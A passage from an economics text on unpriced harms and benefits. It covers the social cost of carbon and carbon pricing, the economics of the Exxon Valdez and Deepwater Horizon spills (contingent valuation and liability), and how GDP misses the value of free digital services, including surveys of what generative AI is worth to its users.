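If they are right, every official figure is far too low. Even the bottom of their 95 per cent range, $399, is twice the EPA's central value. But there is only one global temperature, so they have few independent observations, and anything else that hurt the world economy in warm years could distort the result. The result held when they controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates. Like the earlier studies, they also had to extrapolate from the effects of small, fading changes in temperature to those of large, permanent ones. Their figure has changed between versions. Lazarus (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, discussed a draft that gave $1,056, and the November 2024 draft by Bilal and Känzig gave $1,367 with an output loss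 of only 12 per cent per degree. The final estimate also implies that world GDP per head would be over 20 per cent higher today without the warming since 1960. It is surprising that nobody noticed such a large loss, although they reply that it built up in steps too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. It seems best to treat $1,200 as a serious possibility rather than as the new central estimate.

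Unlike the deaths from coal smoke, much of this harm would eventually lower GDP, through smaller harvests and slower work. But it would do so decades later and mostly in other countries, so the emitting country's GDP today shows almost none of it.

### The official US value in 2026

The US government no longer has an official value for the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies began using one regularly after a court ruled in 2008 that the value of cutting carbon emissions, though uncertain, was "certainly not zero". The first Trump administration kept the existing models but counted mainly harm inside the United States and discounted at 3 and 7 per cent. This produced values of $1 to $7 a tonne, according to Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024). In January 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the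 group of agencies that had maintained the official estimate. In May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies not to put a money value on emissions, even where the courts required them to count the tonnes, because the uncertainties "are too great".

The February 2026 repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles shows how this instruction can affect a decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. Without counting climate damage, it estimated a net effect between a loss of $180 billion and a gain of $920 billion. The $920 billion gain equals about $110 per tonne of added emissions, so if a tonne does more harm than that, even the most favourable of the EPA's four scenarios becomes a loss. For cars alone, Resources for the Future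 estimated that the repeal would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050, counting climate damage and all the fuel drivers would have saved.

Clark is right that the estimates vary enormously. But the increase from single figures to $51 came from counting harm to people in other countries and choosing a different discount rate, not from new uncertainty about the climate, and officials can publish results for several such choices. Warming could do far more harm than expected but could not do much good, so uncertainty about the climate raises the average harm. A government that distrusts the estimates can choose an emissions target and base its carbon value on the cost of meeting it. Britain does this, and in 2021 it adopted a central value of £241 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

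Whether to count harm abroad is a harder question. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of $80 for cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide. If a tonne does $149 of harm worldwide, the United States would gain from making the cut only if it suffered more than half of that harm. If a tonne does $1,200 of harm, 7 per cent would be enough. At the lower figure, each country does best to leave the cuts to others, as with other public goods.

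### What carbon prices have done

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor a tonne, about $30, and had raised it to over 1,100 kronor, about $130, by 2018. The tax covers roughly 40 per cent of Swedish emissions, mostly from motor and heating fuels. In *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, Andersson (2019) compared Sweden with a combination of other rich countries that had matched its transport emissions before the tax. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions averaged about 11 per cent lower than the combination's. Sweden had also extended value-added tax to petrol, and Andersson attributed about 6 of the 11 points to the carbon tax. The effect on output seems to have been small. Metcalf and Stock (2023) compared European countries in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Europe's Carbon Taxes* and found no clear sign that the taxes had reduced GDP or employment.

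The European Union chose emissions trading instead. Since 2005 it has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and it later added flights within Europe and shipping. Firms must hold a permit for every tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell permits. The system covers about 40 per cent of EU emissions. Governments issued too many permits at first, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. It was below €10 for most of 2012 to 2017 and reached about €100 in early 2023.

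The European Union's carbon permits reduced emissions even when they were cheap. Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* that the system cut emissions by 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016. In *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance*, Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) compared regulated plants with similar unregulated ones and found a cut of about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, with no significant loss of profits or jobs among regulated firms.

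The most thorough review is Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues' *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024). It covers 80 evaluations of 21 schemes and finds that the schemes cut emissions by 5 to 21 per cent, or 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. These cuts are relative to what emissions would have been without the scheme, so emissions can still rise in a growing economy. The review is good evidence that carbon prices reduce emissions, but cuts of this size are far too small to stop the warming.

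Low prices are one likely reason. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. That average is about a ninth of the EPA's $190, and it falls to about $6 when spread over all emissions, priced or not. In Europe and Central Asia the average is $68, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. These comparisons are rough, because schemes differ in whom they exempt or compensate, and fuel duties also discourage emissions. Still, $21 is less than half of even the old $51 estimate, so most governments could raise their prices substantially before the dispute over the exact harm mattered.

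### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

Sweden sets a price on emissions, while the EU caps their quantity and lets the price adjust. If a government knew the exact cost of cutting emissions, it could get the same result either way. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows how to choose between them when the government doesn't know that cost.

Suppose each tonne does 100 of harm, and the government expects the cost of cutting a tonne to rise steadily from almost nothing for the first to 100 for the 100-millionth. A tax of 100 per tonne and a cap that forces a cut of 100 million tonnes then look equivalent. If every tonne turns out to cost 40 more to cut than expected, firms facing the tax cut 60 million tonnes and pay the tax on the rest. This is the best outcome, because any further cut would cost more than the harm it prevents. Under the cap, firms must cut another 40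 million tonnes at costs rising from 100 to 140 per tonne, which in total is 800 million more than the harm those cuts prevent. If every tonne turns out to cost 40 less to cut than expected, the cap loses the same amount because firms stop cutting too soon.

The cap does better if harm rises steeply with emissions. If emissions must fall by at least 100 million tonnes to avoid a disaster, the tax in the example fails to prevent it when costs are high. Weitzman's rule is therefore to fix the price when the cost of cutting rises faster than the harm, and to fix the quantity when the harm rises faster. One year's carbon dioxide adds very little to the stock built up since the industrial revolution, so the harm per tonne barely depends on that year's total. This favours a tax, at least over periods short enough for the government to correct the rate later. A threshold in the climate would favour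 a cap on total emissions over decades, although nobody knows exactly where such thresholds are.

The EU now mixes the two. Its market stability reserve withholds permits from auction when there is a surplus and releases some when supply is tight. It has removed over 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). A second trading system, for road transport and buildings, is due to start in 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that ministers have doubled the number of extra permits the reserve can release when the price passes €45, from 20 million to 40 million. This should slow a price rise but doesn't cap the price.

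### Rebates and border charges

Poor households spend a larger share of their income on energy than rich ones, so a carbon tax on its own often burdens them more. But rich households emit more in total, so a government can protect poor ones by returning the revenue in equal shares. Suppose three households emit 8, 14 and 26 tonnes a year. At $50 a tonne, they pay $400, $700 and $1,300 in tax. If the government shares the $2,400 equally, each gets $800, so the smallest emitter gains $400, the middle one gains $100 and the largest loses $500. All three still save $50 in tax for each tonne they cut. An equal rebate works less well for a poor family with an old oil boiler or a long drive to work, and such families may need separate help.

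The other common objection is that factories will move abroad and emit as much there. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit costs €70, a European steelmaker has an extra cost of €140 that a foreign rival may not have. The EU first dealt with this by giving industry most of its permits free. Free permits still reward a firm for cutting emissions, since it can sell those it no longer needs, but the public loses the revenue. And where firms get more free permits for producing more, the price of steel does not rise enough to reflect the full harm from its emissions.

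Since January 2026 the EU has also charged importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and some other goods for the emissions from making them, less any carbon price paid abroad. This gives other countries a reason to tax those emissions and keep the money. The charge does not help European firms when they export, and foreign producers may send Europe their cleanest steel and sell the rest elsewhere.

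So far there is little evidence of factories leaving. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no sign that the system had shifted emissions abroad. But most of these firms had free permits and faced low prices, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen without that protection. Industry has used the same worry to slow the change. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed letting companies keep free permits for longer and use international credits from 2036 (CNA, *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*, 2026). Neder (2026), writing for the campaign group Sandbag in *EU ETS amendments*, objects that the plan weakens the system and hands revenue from permit sales to industry.

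### Why some governments repealed their taxes

Australia began charging large emitters A$23 a tonne in July 2012. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election with repeal as his central promise, and his government had abolished the charge by July 2014. In France, the yellow vest protests of 2018 forced the government to cancel a planned increase in its carbon tax. Most of the tax's revenue had gone to purposes other than rebates.

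Canada's federal fuel charge reached C$80 a tonne in 2024, and the government returned about 90 per cent of the money to households as rebates. Most households got back more than they paid in the charge itself. Opposition still grew as the cost of living rose, and Mark Carney ended the charge from April 2025, soon after becoming prime minister. He kept a carbon price for large industrial emitters. Largely because the fuel charge ended, the world's carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent that year, according to H2 Bulletin.

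One reason is that drivers saw the cost whenever they bought petrol, whereas the rebate arrived separately a few times a year. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) found that many people in Canada and Switzerland underestimated their rebates or did not know about them. The climate benefit is even harder to notice, because it comes later and goes mostly to foreigners.

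A carbon tax can be repealed despite evidence that it works. British Columbia introduced one in 2008 at C$10 a tonne and used the revenue to cut other taxes. Murray and Rivers (2015) reviewed the evidence in *British Columbia's revenue-neutral carbon tax* and concluded that the tax had reduced emissions by 5 to 15 per cent with little effect on the overall economy. The province scrapped the consumer tax on the same day the federal charge ended.

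Sweden has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991. The government introduced the tax alongside large cuts in income tax, raised it gradually and for many years charged industry a much lower rate. The lower rate made the tax easier to accept, but it also gave factories less reason than motorists to cut their emissions, even though a tonne from either does the same harm.

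## Oil spills: clean-up that counts as output, and liability for the damage

A power station emits carbon dioxide whenever it runs, so a government can tax each tonne. Oil spills are rare accidents, and governments mostly make the company pay afterwards. The amount depends on how officials and courts value the damage, much of which is to birds, marshes and beaches that nobody sells.

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez left the shipping lanes to avoid icebergs, hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and released 11 million gallons of crude oil. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well released 134 million gallons of oil over about three months, the largest marine oil spill in American history.

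### What the spills did to GDP

Some of the harm lowered GDP. Fishing crews who could not work had no catch to sell, hotels lost guests, and a government ban on deepwater drilling left rigs idle. The national loss was smaller than the local one because tourists went elsewhere in the country. The Picayune Item's *Oil spill's economic damage may not go beyond Gulf* reported that people who might have gone to Pensacola, Florida, were considering Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, while clean-up crews booked the empty rooms on the Gulf.

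BCA Research (2010), an investment research firm, estimated that BP spent around $6 billion on the clean-up in the first three months, with 46,000 people at work at the peak. By comparison, Louisiana's coastal fishing and tourism together were worth about $680 million a year. Alaska's economy had also grown during a spill clean-up. The state lost more than 20,000 jobs in 1986 and 1987 when oil prices slumped, but according to Anchorage Daily News (2010), its economy grew faster in 1989, the year of the spill there, than in any year since.

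Whether clean-up work adds to GDP depends on who buys it. When BP hires a boat to skim oil, the boat owner's value added rises and BP's falls by the same amount, because BP has bought an input but has nothing more to sell. When a state government hires the same boat, GDP rises, because statisticians count government services as final output. If BP later reimburses the state, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) records the payment as a transfer, which does not reverse the rise in GDP. BP's own spending could still raise GDP indirectly, because more than 9 per cent of American workers were unemployed in 2010 and the people BP hired spent their wages in local shops.

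GDP did not count the dead wildlife. Searchers found 22,600 dead birds after the Exxon Valdez spill, and scientists thought the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000. When a family gave up a free day at the beach, GDP reflected only the petrol and ice cream they didn't buy, not the enjoyment they lost. Even lost recreation is hard to measure. One study put the loss to recreational anglers after Deepwater Horizon at nearly $600 million, but the Berkeley economist Kenneth Train disputed the study's methods, as Retraction Watch's *How much do oil spills cost?* describes.

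Most forecasters in 2010 expected the spill to make little difference to national output. Marketplace's *One economic boost we could live without* (2010) reported a JPMorgan Chase economist's calculation that hiring for the clean-up might outweigh the losses in fishing, tourism and drilling, and so raise GDP slightly. J. Steven Landefeld, then head of BEA, told the programme that such a boost was "simply an economic reality". The Fiscal Times' *Prime Numbers* (2010) noted that the Gulf industries most affected made up 1.5 per cent of US GDP, and the Picayune Item put the cost of a six-month drilling ban at about 0.03 per cent of the economy. But in The Week's *Will the BP spill cause a double-dip recession?*, the analyst David Kotok warned of a new recession if the oil entered the Gulf Stream and spread up the East Coast.

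The oil did not spread up the coast, and the recession did not happen. Nobody can check the milder forecasts, because BEA cannot separate the effects of the spill from everything else in its data. BP's $6 billion was less than 0.2 per cent of one quarter's GDP, so even a large error in the JPMorgan estimate would not have shown up in the GDP figures.

### Asking people what they would pay

When a spill closes a fishery, the loss is roughly the missing catch multiplied by its price, less the costs the fishermen save. But many Americans who had no plans to visit Alaska minded what happened to Prince William Sound. Economists call this passive use value, the value people place on something's existence even if they never use it. Since it doesn't show up in what people buy, economists measure it with a survey method called contingent valuation. Interviewers describe the damage and a plan to prevent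 it, then ask people whether they would pay a given sum for the plan.

The State of Alaska commissioned such a survey for its case against Exxon. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports that designing it took 18 months and included four pilot surveys. Interviewers then spoke to 1,043 people across the country for about 40 minutes each. They described the spill and said that no bird species was in danger of extinction and that bird numbers should recover in three to five years. They then proposed that two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, and asked each person whether they would vote for this if it cost their household a one-off extra tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell from 67 per cent at $10 to 34 per cent at $120.

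A follow-up question with a higher or lower amount narrowed the range further. Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30, and multiplied this by roughly 91 million English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion. They chose the median to be cautious. A total should use the mean, which is higher because some households would pay far more than the rest. Even a low estimate of the mean, $54, gives $4.9 billion. Also to be cautious, they showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a vote against.

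The size of the claim depended heavily on the method used to value the damage. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites an estimate of only $4 million for the recreation lost in Prince William Sound, so almost all of the damage value came from people's answers to a hypothetical question.

### The case against the surveys, and the panel's reply

Exxon sponsored research attacking the method, published in Hausman's *Contingent valuation a critical assessment* (1993). BP later funded another critical book, which Whitehead (2024) reviews in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*. Alaska had paid for the survey, so both sides had a stake in the outcome, but the critics' evidence deserves an answer regardless of who funded it.

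People often say they would pay more than they actually do. In a Norwegian experiment, people offered far more money when researchers asked whether they would join an environmental organisation than when the same people were given a chance to join. Across 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and a later review of 87 studies estimated that hypothetical payments were about twice the real ones.

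A more damaging finding is that the answers may hardly depend on how much harm the plan prevents. When researchers asked people what they would pay to stop birds dying in oil-filled ponds, the average was about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Critics suspect that people are paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that the surveys should have to pass an adding-up test. What people would pay to save the otters, plus what they would pay to save the birds once the otters were safe, should equal what they would pay to save both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, later called the method "hopeless" and thought that people were often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

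The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for valuing spill damage, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to settle the matter. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, conceded a good deal to the critics. They accepted that hypothetical answers tend to be too high, and noted that a household willing to pay $50 to prevent one spill could not pay $50 for every other environmental cause as well. They also found the bird result hard to explain as rational choice, although respondents had been told that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", which may have sounded similar.

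But the panel rejected the claim that such surveys contain no useful information. Firms use similar surveys to forecast sales of new products, and courts accept other imperfect evidence of damage. The panel concluded that a good survey could be the "starting point" for assessing damages in court. It said interviewers should normally meet people in person, ask them to vote on a specific tax, and remind them of other uses for the money and other places the spill did not touch. Where there is doubt, the design should lean towards a low figure. The panel considered a survey unreliable if its answers did not vary adequately with the amount of damage.

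This argument seems right. Leaving out passive use because it is hard to measure would have put the damage to the public from the Exxon Valdez spill at a few million dollars, which is much harder to believe than $2.8 billion. But the argument only supports using the surveys as evidence, and gives little reason to trust the exact total.

### The survey after Deepwater Horizon

The team that valued the Gulf spill for the government designed its survey to address the objection about the amount of damage. Interviewers spoke to 3,656 adults in 2013 and 2014. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes the plan people voted on, which would have companies drill a relief well alongside each new well so that crews could stop a blowout within days. Some people heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard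 about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles.

| One-off tax | In favour, shorter list of damage | In favour, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

The votes give a low estimate of the average. With the longer list, the 28.1 per cent who would pay at least $435 are counted at $435. The 6.5 per cent who would pay $265 but not $435 are counted at $265, and so on down to zero for those who would not pay even $15. The average is about $153 a household, or $17.2 billion across 112.6 million households.

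Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax it was higher for the longer list, so the survey passed the test that the bird study failed. But the extra damage raised the average only from $136 to $153, and nobody knows whether dolphins, corals and turtles should have added more. The survey did not include an adding-up test. The average also depends heavily on the highest tax, $435, because the people who accepted it account for about four-fifths of the $153. If the highest tax had been $265, the same arithmetic would have given about $105.

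If people said they would pay twice what they really would, the total would be $8.6 billion. BP agreed to pay $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The negotiators' reasoning is confidential, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Who paid what

| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon (BP) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | over $2 billion | about $14 billion |
| Damage to natural resources | $1 billion, including $100 million in criminal restitution | $8.8 billion |
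| Fines and civil penalties | $25 million, after a court forgave $125 million | $5.5 billion civil, $1.3 billion criminal |
| Compensation for private losses | about $500 million | at least $7.8 billion |

Carson compares the survey's figure of about $3 billion with a settlement of about $3 billion, but that settlement includes Exxon's spending on the clean-up. Respondents were valuing the damage that the spill did despite the clean-up, so the fairer comparison is with the $1 billion. The law required the government to spend its natural resource money, unlike tax revenue, on restoring what the oil had damaged or acquiring similar resources.

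BP's 2016 settlement with the federal government and five states came to $20.8 billion. It included the $8.8 billion for natural resources and the $5.5 billion penalty, and most of the rest compensated state and local governments for economic losses. BEA recorded the whole sum in the last quarter of 2015 as a transfer from business to government. Corporate profits fell, government receipts rose by the same amount, and national income did not change. GDP included neither the damage to wildlife in 2010 nor the payment for it. By early 2018 BP put its total bill for the spill at about $65 billion before tax.

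Taxpayers covered part of that bill. American companies cannot deduct fines from their taxable income, but they can usually deduct compensation and the cost of restoration. If BP deducted everything in the settlement except the $5.5 billion penalty, it saved about $5.4 billion at the 35 per cent tax rate of the time. Critics found this outrageous, but it need not make companies careless. Safety equipment is also deductible, so the tax rate reduces the cost of preventing a spill by the same proportion as the cost of paying for one.

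In the Exxon case, an Alaskan jury also awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to any compensation for victims. An appeal court halved the award to $2.5 billion, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut it to about $500 million, according to the National Ocean Economics Program's *Environmental & Recreational (Non-Market) Values*. The court held that punitive damages in such maritime cases should not exceed the compensation. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages make sense as a deterrent mainly where wrongdoers often escape. If only one in four is caught, that one should pay four times the harm. A spill of 11 million gallons is certain to be noticed, so on this view Exxon should have paid for all the harm and nothing more. But if the public's loss was at least $2.8 billion, the $1 billion it received fell well short.

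### How liability deters, and what a cap does

Suppose a safety system costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion spill from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The system prevents $25 million of expected harm a year. A company that must pay for all the harm will install it, but a company whose liability is capped at $75 million will not, because it would save only $375,000 a year in expected damages.

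After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which imposes strict liability for spills but capped damages from an offshore well at $75 million. The cap does not limit liability for clean-up costs, and it does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a relevant federal safety rule. BP waived the cap after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and a judge later found the company grossly negligent. The government had raised the cap to about $168 million by 2023, still a tiny fraction of what BP paid. Defenders of a cap say that smaller drillers could not insure themselves without one. They may be right, but in that case people on the coast are bearing the risk of those wells without being paid for it.

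Shavell compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and with taxes in a 2011 article. The choice between them depends largely on who knows the risk, and BP's engineers knew far more about their well than a tax office could. Under liability, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred, and the company works out how to avoid it. An official who writes a safety rule has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and one who sets a tax on risky drilling has to know how likely each well is to blow out.

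Companies do not always act on what they know, though. Before oil first left Valdez, a risk assessment predicted that, without special precautions, an accident very like the one in 1989 would cause a major spill about every ten years. Carson reports that some of the main precautions, including escort tugs, later lapsed because they seemed expensive and unnecessary. If a spill does $2.8 billion of damage once a decade, preventing it is worth about $280 million a year, not counting the clean-up.

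Liability also works only if the company can pay, because damages beyond what it owns give it no extra reason to take care. Exxon and BP could pay, but many tankers belonged to shell companies with few other assets. Carson says the 1990 Act required $1 billion of insurance for these tankers. An insurer with that much at stake has good reason to inspect the ship and charge more if it is badly run. Safety rules and taxes depend less on a company's wealth, because they apply before any accident.

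Someone must also be able and willing to sue. A household that has lost $30 of passive use value will not hire a lawyer, so the Act lets governments claim for natural resources on the public's behalf. Oil is fairly easy to trace to a ship or well, but a person with lung disease can rarely prove which power station caused it. This is one reason a tax suits coal smoke better than lawsuits do.

The systems also differ in what they cost to run. Inspectors must visit every rig, whereas courts act only after a spill. But court cases can be slow and expensive, and Exxon's opponents waited nearly 20 years for the Supreme Court's ruling. A tax on each barrel of oil is cheap to collect. In 2010 the United States charged 8 cents a barrel for a fund that pays for spills when the owner cannot or will not, but careful and careless companies paid the same rate. The penalty under the Clean Water Act is closer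 to Pigou's tax, because it depends on the number of barrels spilled. The maximum at the time was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 for gross negligence, and BP's $5.5 billion penalty worked out at about $1,700 a barrel.

Shavell concluded that rules and liability often work best together, and American oil law uses both. The 1990 Act made shippers liable and required tankers to have double hulls. The Coast Guard also adopted a plan for Prince William Sound much like the one in the Alaskan survey. Carson and colleagues report that a tanker with a steering fault later came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it away.

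### Whether spills fell after 1990

Carson says that the Act made tanker spills rarer and less severe in the United States than in the rest of the world. Worldwide figures from ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation, fit this through the 1990s, when large spills fell only slightly, from about nine a year in the 1980s to nearly eight. Large spills then dropped to about three a year in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, as other countries also required double hulls. This suggests that hull design mattered a great deal, and it is hard to say how much of the American improvement came from the threat of damages. That threat may also have led companies to train crews or plan for emergencies better, but we cannot separate those effects from the effect of stronger hulls using spill counts alone.

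The cap on damages for offshore wells was much lower than the insurance that Carson describes for tankers, and the largest American spill came from a well. Deterrence theory would predict this, but it is only one accident. The well also blew out even though BP had a strong financial reason to be careful. The company was rich enough to pay the eventual bill, and it could have lost the protection of the cap by breaking a safety rule.

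## Wikipedia and open-source software: benefits that GDP leaves out

Wikipedia's benefits to readers are unpriced, like the harm from an oil spill. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, which has 65 million articles according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), and anyone may read or copy them for free. Statisticians value a non-profit institution's output at its cost, so Wikipedia adds to GDP roughly what its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, spends on staff and servers, about $200 million a year. GDP doesn't count the volunteers' hours or what readers would have been willing to pay.

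GDP treats open-source software, which is code anyone may use, change and pass on without paying, in a similar way. According to Korkmaz and colleagues (2024), programmers at an American supercomputing centre developed the Apache web server with federal and state money, and by 2017 it ran an estimated 44.5 per cent of active websites. GDP included the programmers' salaries at the time, but it doesn't count the websites' later use of the program. It does include some of the benefit indirectly, because a shop that runs its website on free software buys fewer inputs and so has higher value added, just as the laundry's value added was lower when it had to buy extra soap. GDP therefore misses more when households use a free good than when firms do.

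Google Search and Facebook earn their money from advertisers. If a shoe company pays Google $5 to advertise a pair of shoes that sells for $100, the advertising is an input to the shoes, so GDP includes the $5 only as part of the $100 and does not count the search results at all. The $5 is also a poor measure of what the results are worth, because advertisers pay for the size of the audience, regardless of how much people benefit. A page that a few readers badly need therefore earns less than a trivial page with a large audience.

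GDP can even fall when a free good replaces a paid one. Suppose households spend $150 million a year on printed encyclopedias and then switch to Wikipedia. If the printers and salesmen find other work, making things that households buy with the money they save, GDP stays the same and people have $150 million of extra goods. If they stay idle, GDP drops by $150 million, although every household still has an encyclopedia. (Encyclopaedia Britannica stopped printing in 2012.)

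Worldwide shipments of digital cameras also fell, from 121 million in 2010 to 24 million in 2016, as people took pictures with their phones instead. Statisticians can partly correct for this by treating a better phone at the same price as a price cut, which raises real GDP. Britain began doing so for smartphones in 2011 and the United States in 2018. The correction doesn't work for Wikipedia because it has always been free.

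### Paying people to give up Facebook

Economists can estimate what a free service is worth by offering people money to do without it. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) gave each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a random sum between $1 and $1,000. The researchers told everyone that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200. If that person had agreed to leave, the researchers paid them only after checking online that they had stayed off Facebook.

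The chance of a real payment gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who needs $60 to give up Facebook loses out by refusing $70 or by accepting $50. The median user needed about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

For whole categories of service, the researchers used a cheaper survey in which all the offers were hypothetical. They collected about 65,000 answers from American internet users over the two years.

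| Service given up for a year | Median compensation, 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |
| Music | $140 | $168 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 |

Many people doubt the highest figures in this table. In Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), an economist wrote that he did not believe the figure for search and that he valued digital maps at close to zero. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that people need search and email for their jobs. That may explain the figures, but it also makes them harder to add to GDP. If people want $17,530 to give up search partly because they would earn less without it, some of that money is wages, which GDP already counts.

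Asking people how much compensation they would need to give something up also tends to produce high answers. People usually want more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. The panel that reviewed oil spill surveys for the US government recommended asking what people would pay instead, because that is more cautious. But Facebook users already have the service, so compensation for losing it is the right measure in principle.

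Real offers don't remove every difficulty either. More than a fifth of the Facebook users apparently valued it at over $1,000 a month. A few may run a business on it, but others may have distrusted the offer or clicked without thinking, since they had only a 1 in 200 chance of being held to their answer. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, the median student wanted €536 to give up the messaging service WhatsApp for a month, while the median person in the American survey would have given up all messaging services for a year for $155. Some gap is reasonable, because Dutch students organise much of their lives on WhatsApp, but this one is very large. Church notes in *How much are search engines worth to you?* that online surveys also leave out the roughly 11 per cent of Americans who were not using the internet.

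Each person was also deciding whether to leave the platform while their friends stayed. This differs from deciding whether they would prefer that the platform didn't exist, which some users in later experiments did prefer.

### Adding the benefits to GDP

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second figure alongside GDP that includes such benefits (the B stands for benefits). Its simplest version adds the value of Facebook, which did not exist in 2003, to GDP for 2017. Facebook had 202 million American users that year, and the median user needed $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, to give it up. That amounts to $102 billion, compared with a GDP of $19.39 trillion. Including it raises real growth over the 14 years from 28.8 per cent to 29.5 per cent, or by 0.05 percentage points a year.

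A second version tries to measure consumer surplus, which requires the price at which nobody would use Facebook. They estimated this price by drawing a straight line through the answers and extending it. The gain comes to $231 billion, or 0.11 points a year. This excludes the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers, because a few careless replies at the extremes can tilt the line. Including them raises the gain to over $1 trillion. The simpler estimate deserves more trust. People spend over 240 hours a year on Facebook, so that estimate values it at about $2 an hour, which seems modest.

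Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the experiment already allows for the data and attention that users are often said to give up in exchange for free services, because anyone who minds the advertisements will accept less money to leave. This holds for harms that users notice and bear themselves. The researchers also accept that GDP measures production, which is why they want an additional figure. Paul Schreyer, head of statistics at the OECD, has suggested that users can be seen as producing their own leisure, with Facebook as one of the inputs. However, the accounts leave out every other kind of household production, which creates a bias. GDP records the loss of paid text messages when WhatsApp replaces them, but neither GDP nor GDP-B records the loss of a weekly meeting in a village hall when Facebook replaces it.

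A later study valued ten digital services in 13 countries at more than $2.5 trillion a year, about 6 per cent of those countries' GDP. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers ranked the services by how willing people were to go without them, then converted the ranking into dollars using the amounts people wanted in return for giving up Facebook. An error in the Facebook figure would therefore affect all the others. Meta, which owns Facebook, was a partner in the study but had no veto over the results.

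### What generative AI is worth to its users

The same method gives large figures for AI. Collis and Brynjolfsson put Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion in 2024, against about $7 billion of US revenue for the main companies (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated it at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). The latest figure, for July 2026, is $183 billion (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*). Between March and July the value per user fell slightly, and all of the growth came from new users.

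In March 2026 the researchers asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. The offers were hypothetical. The average user wanted $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives the $172 billion.

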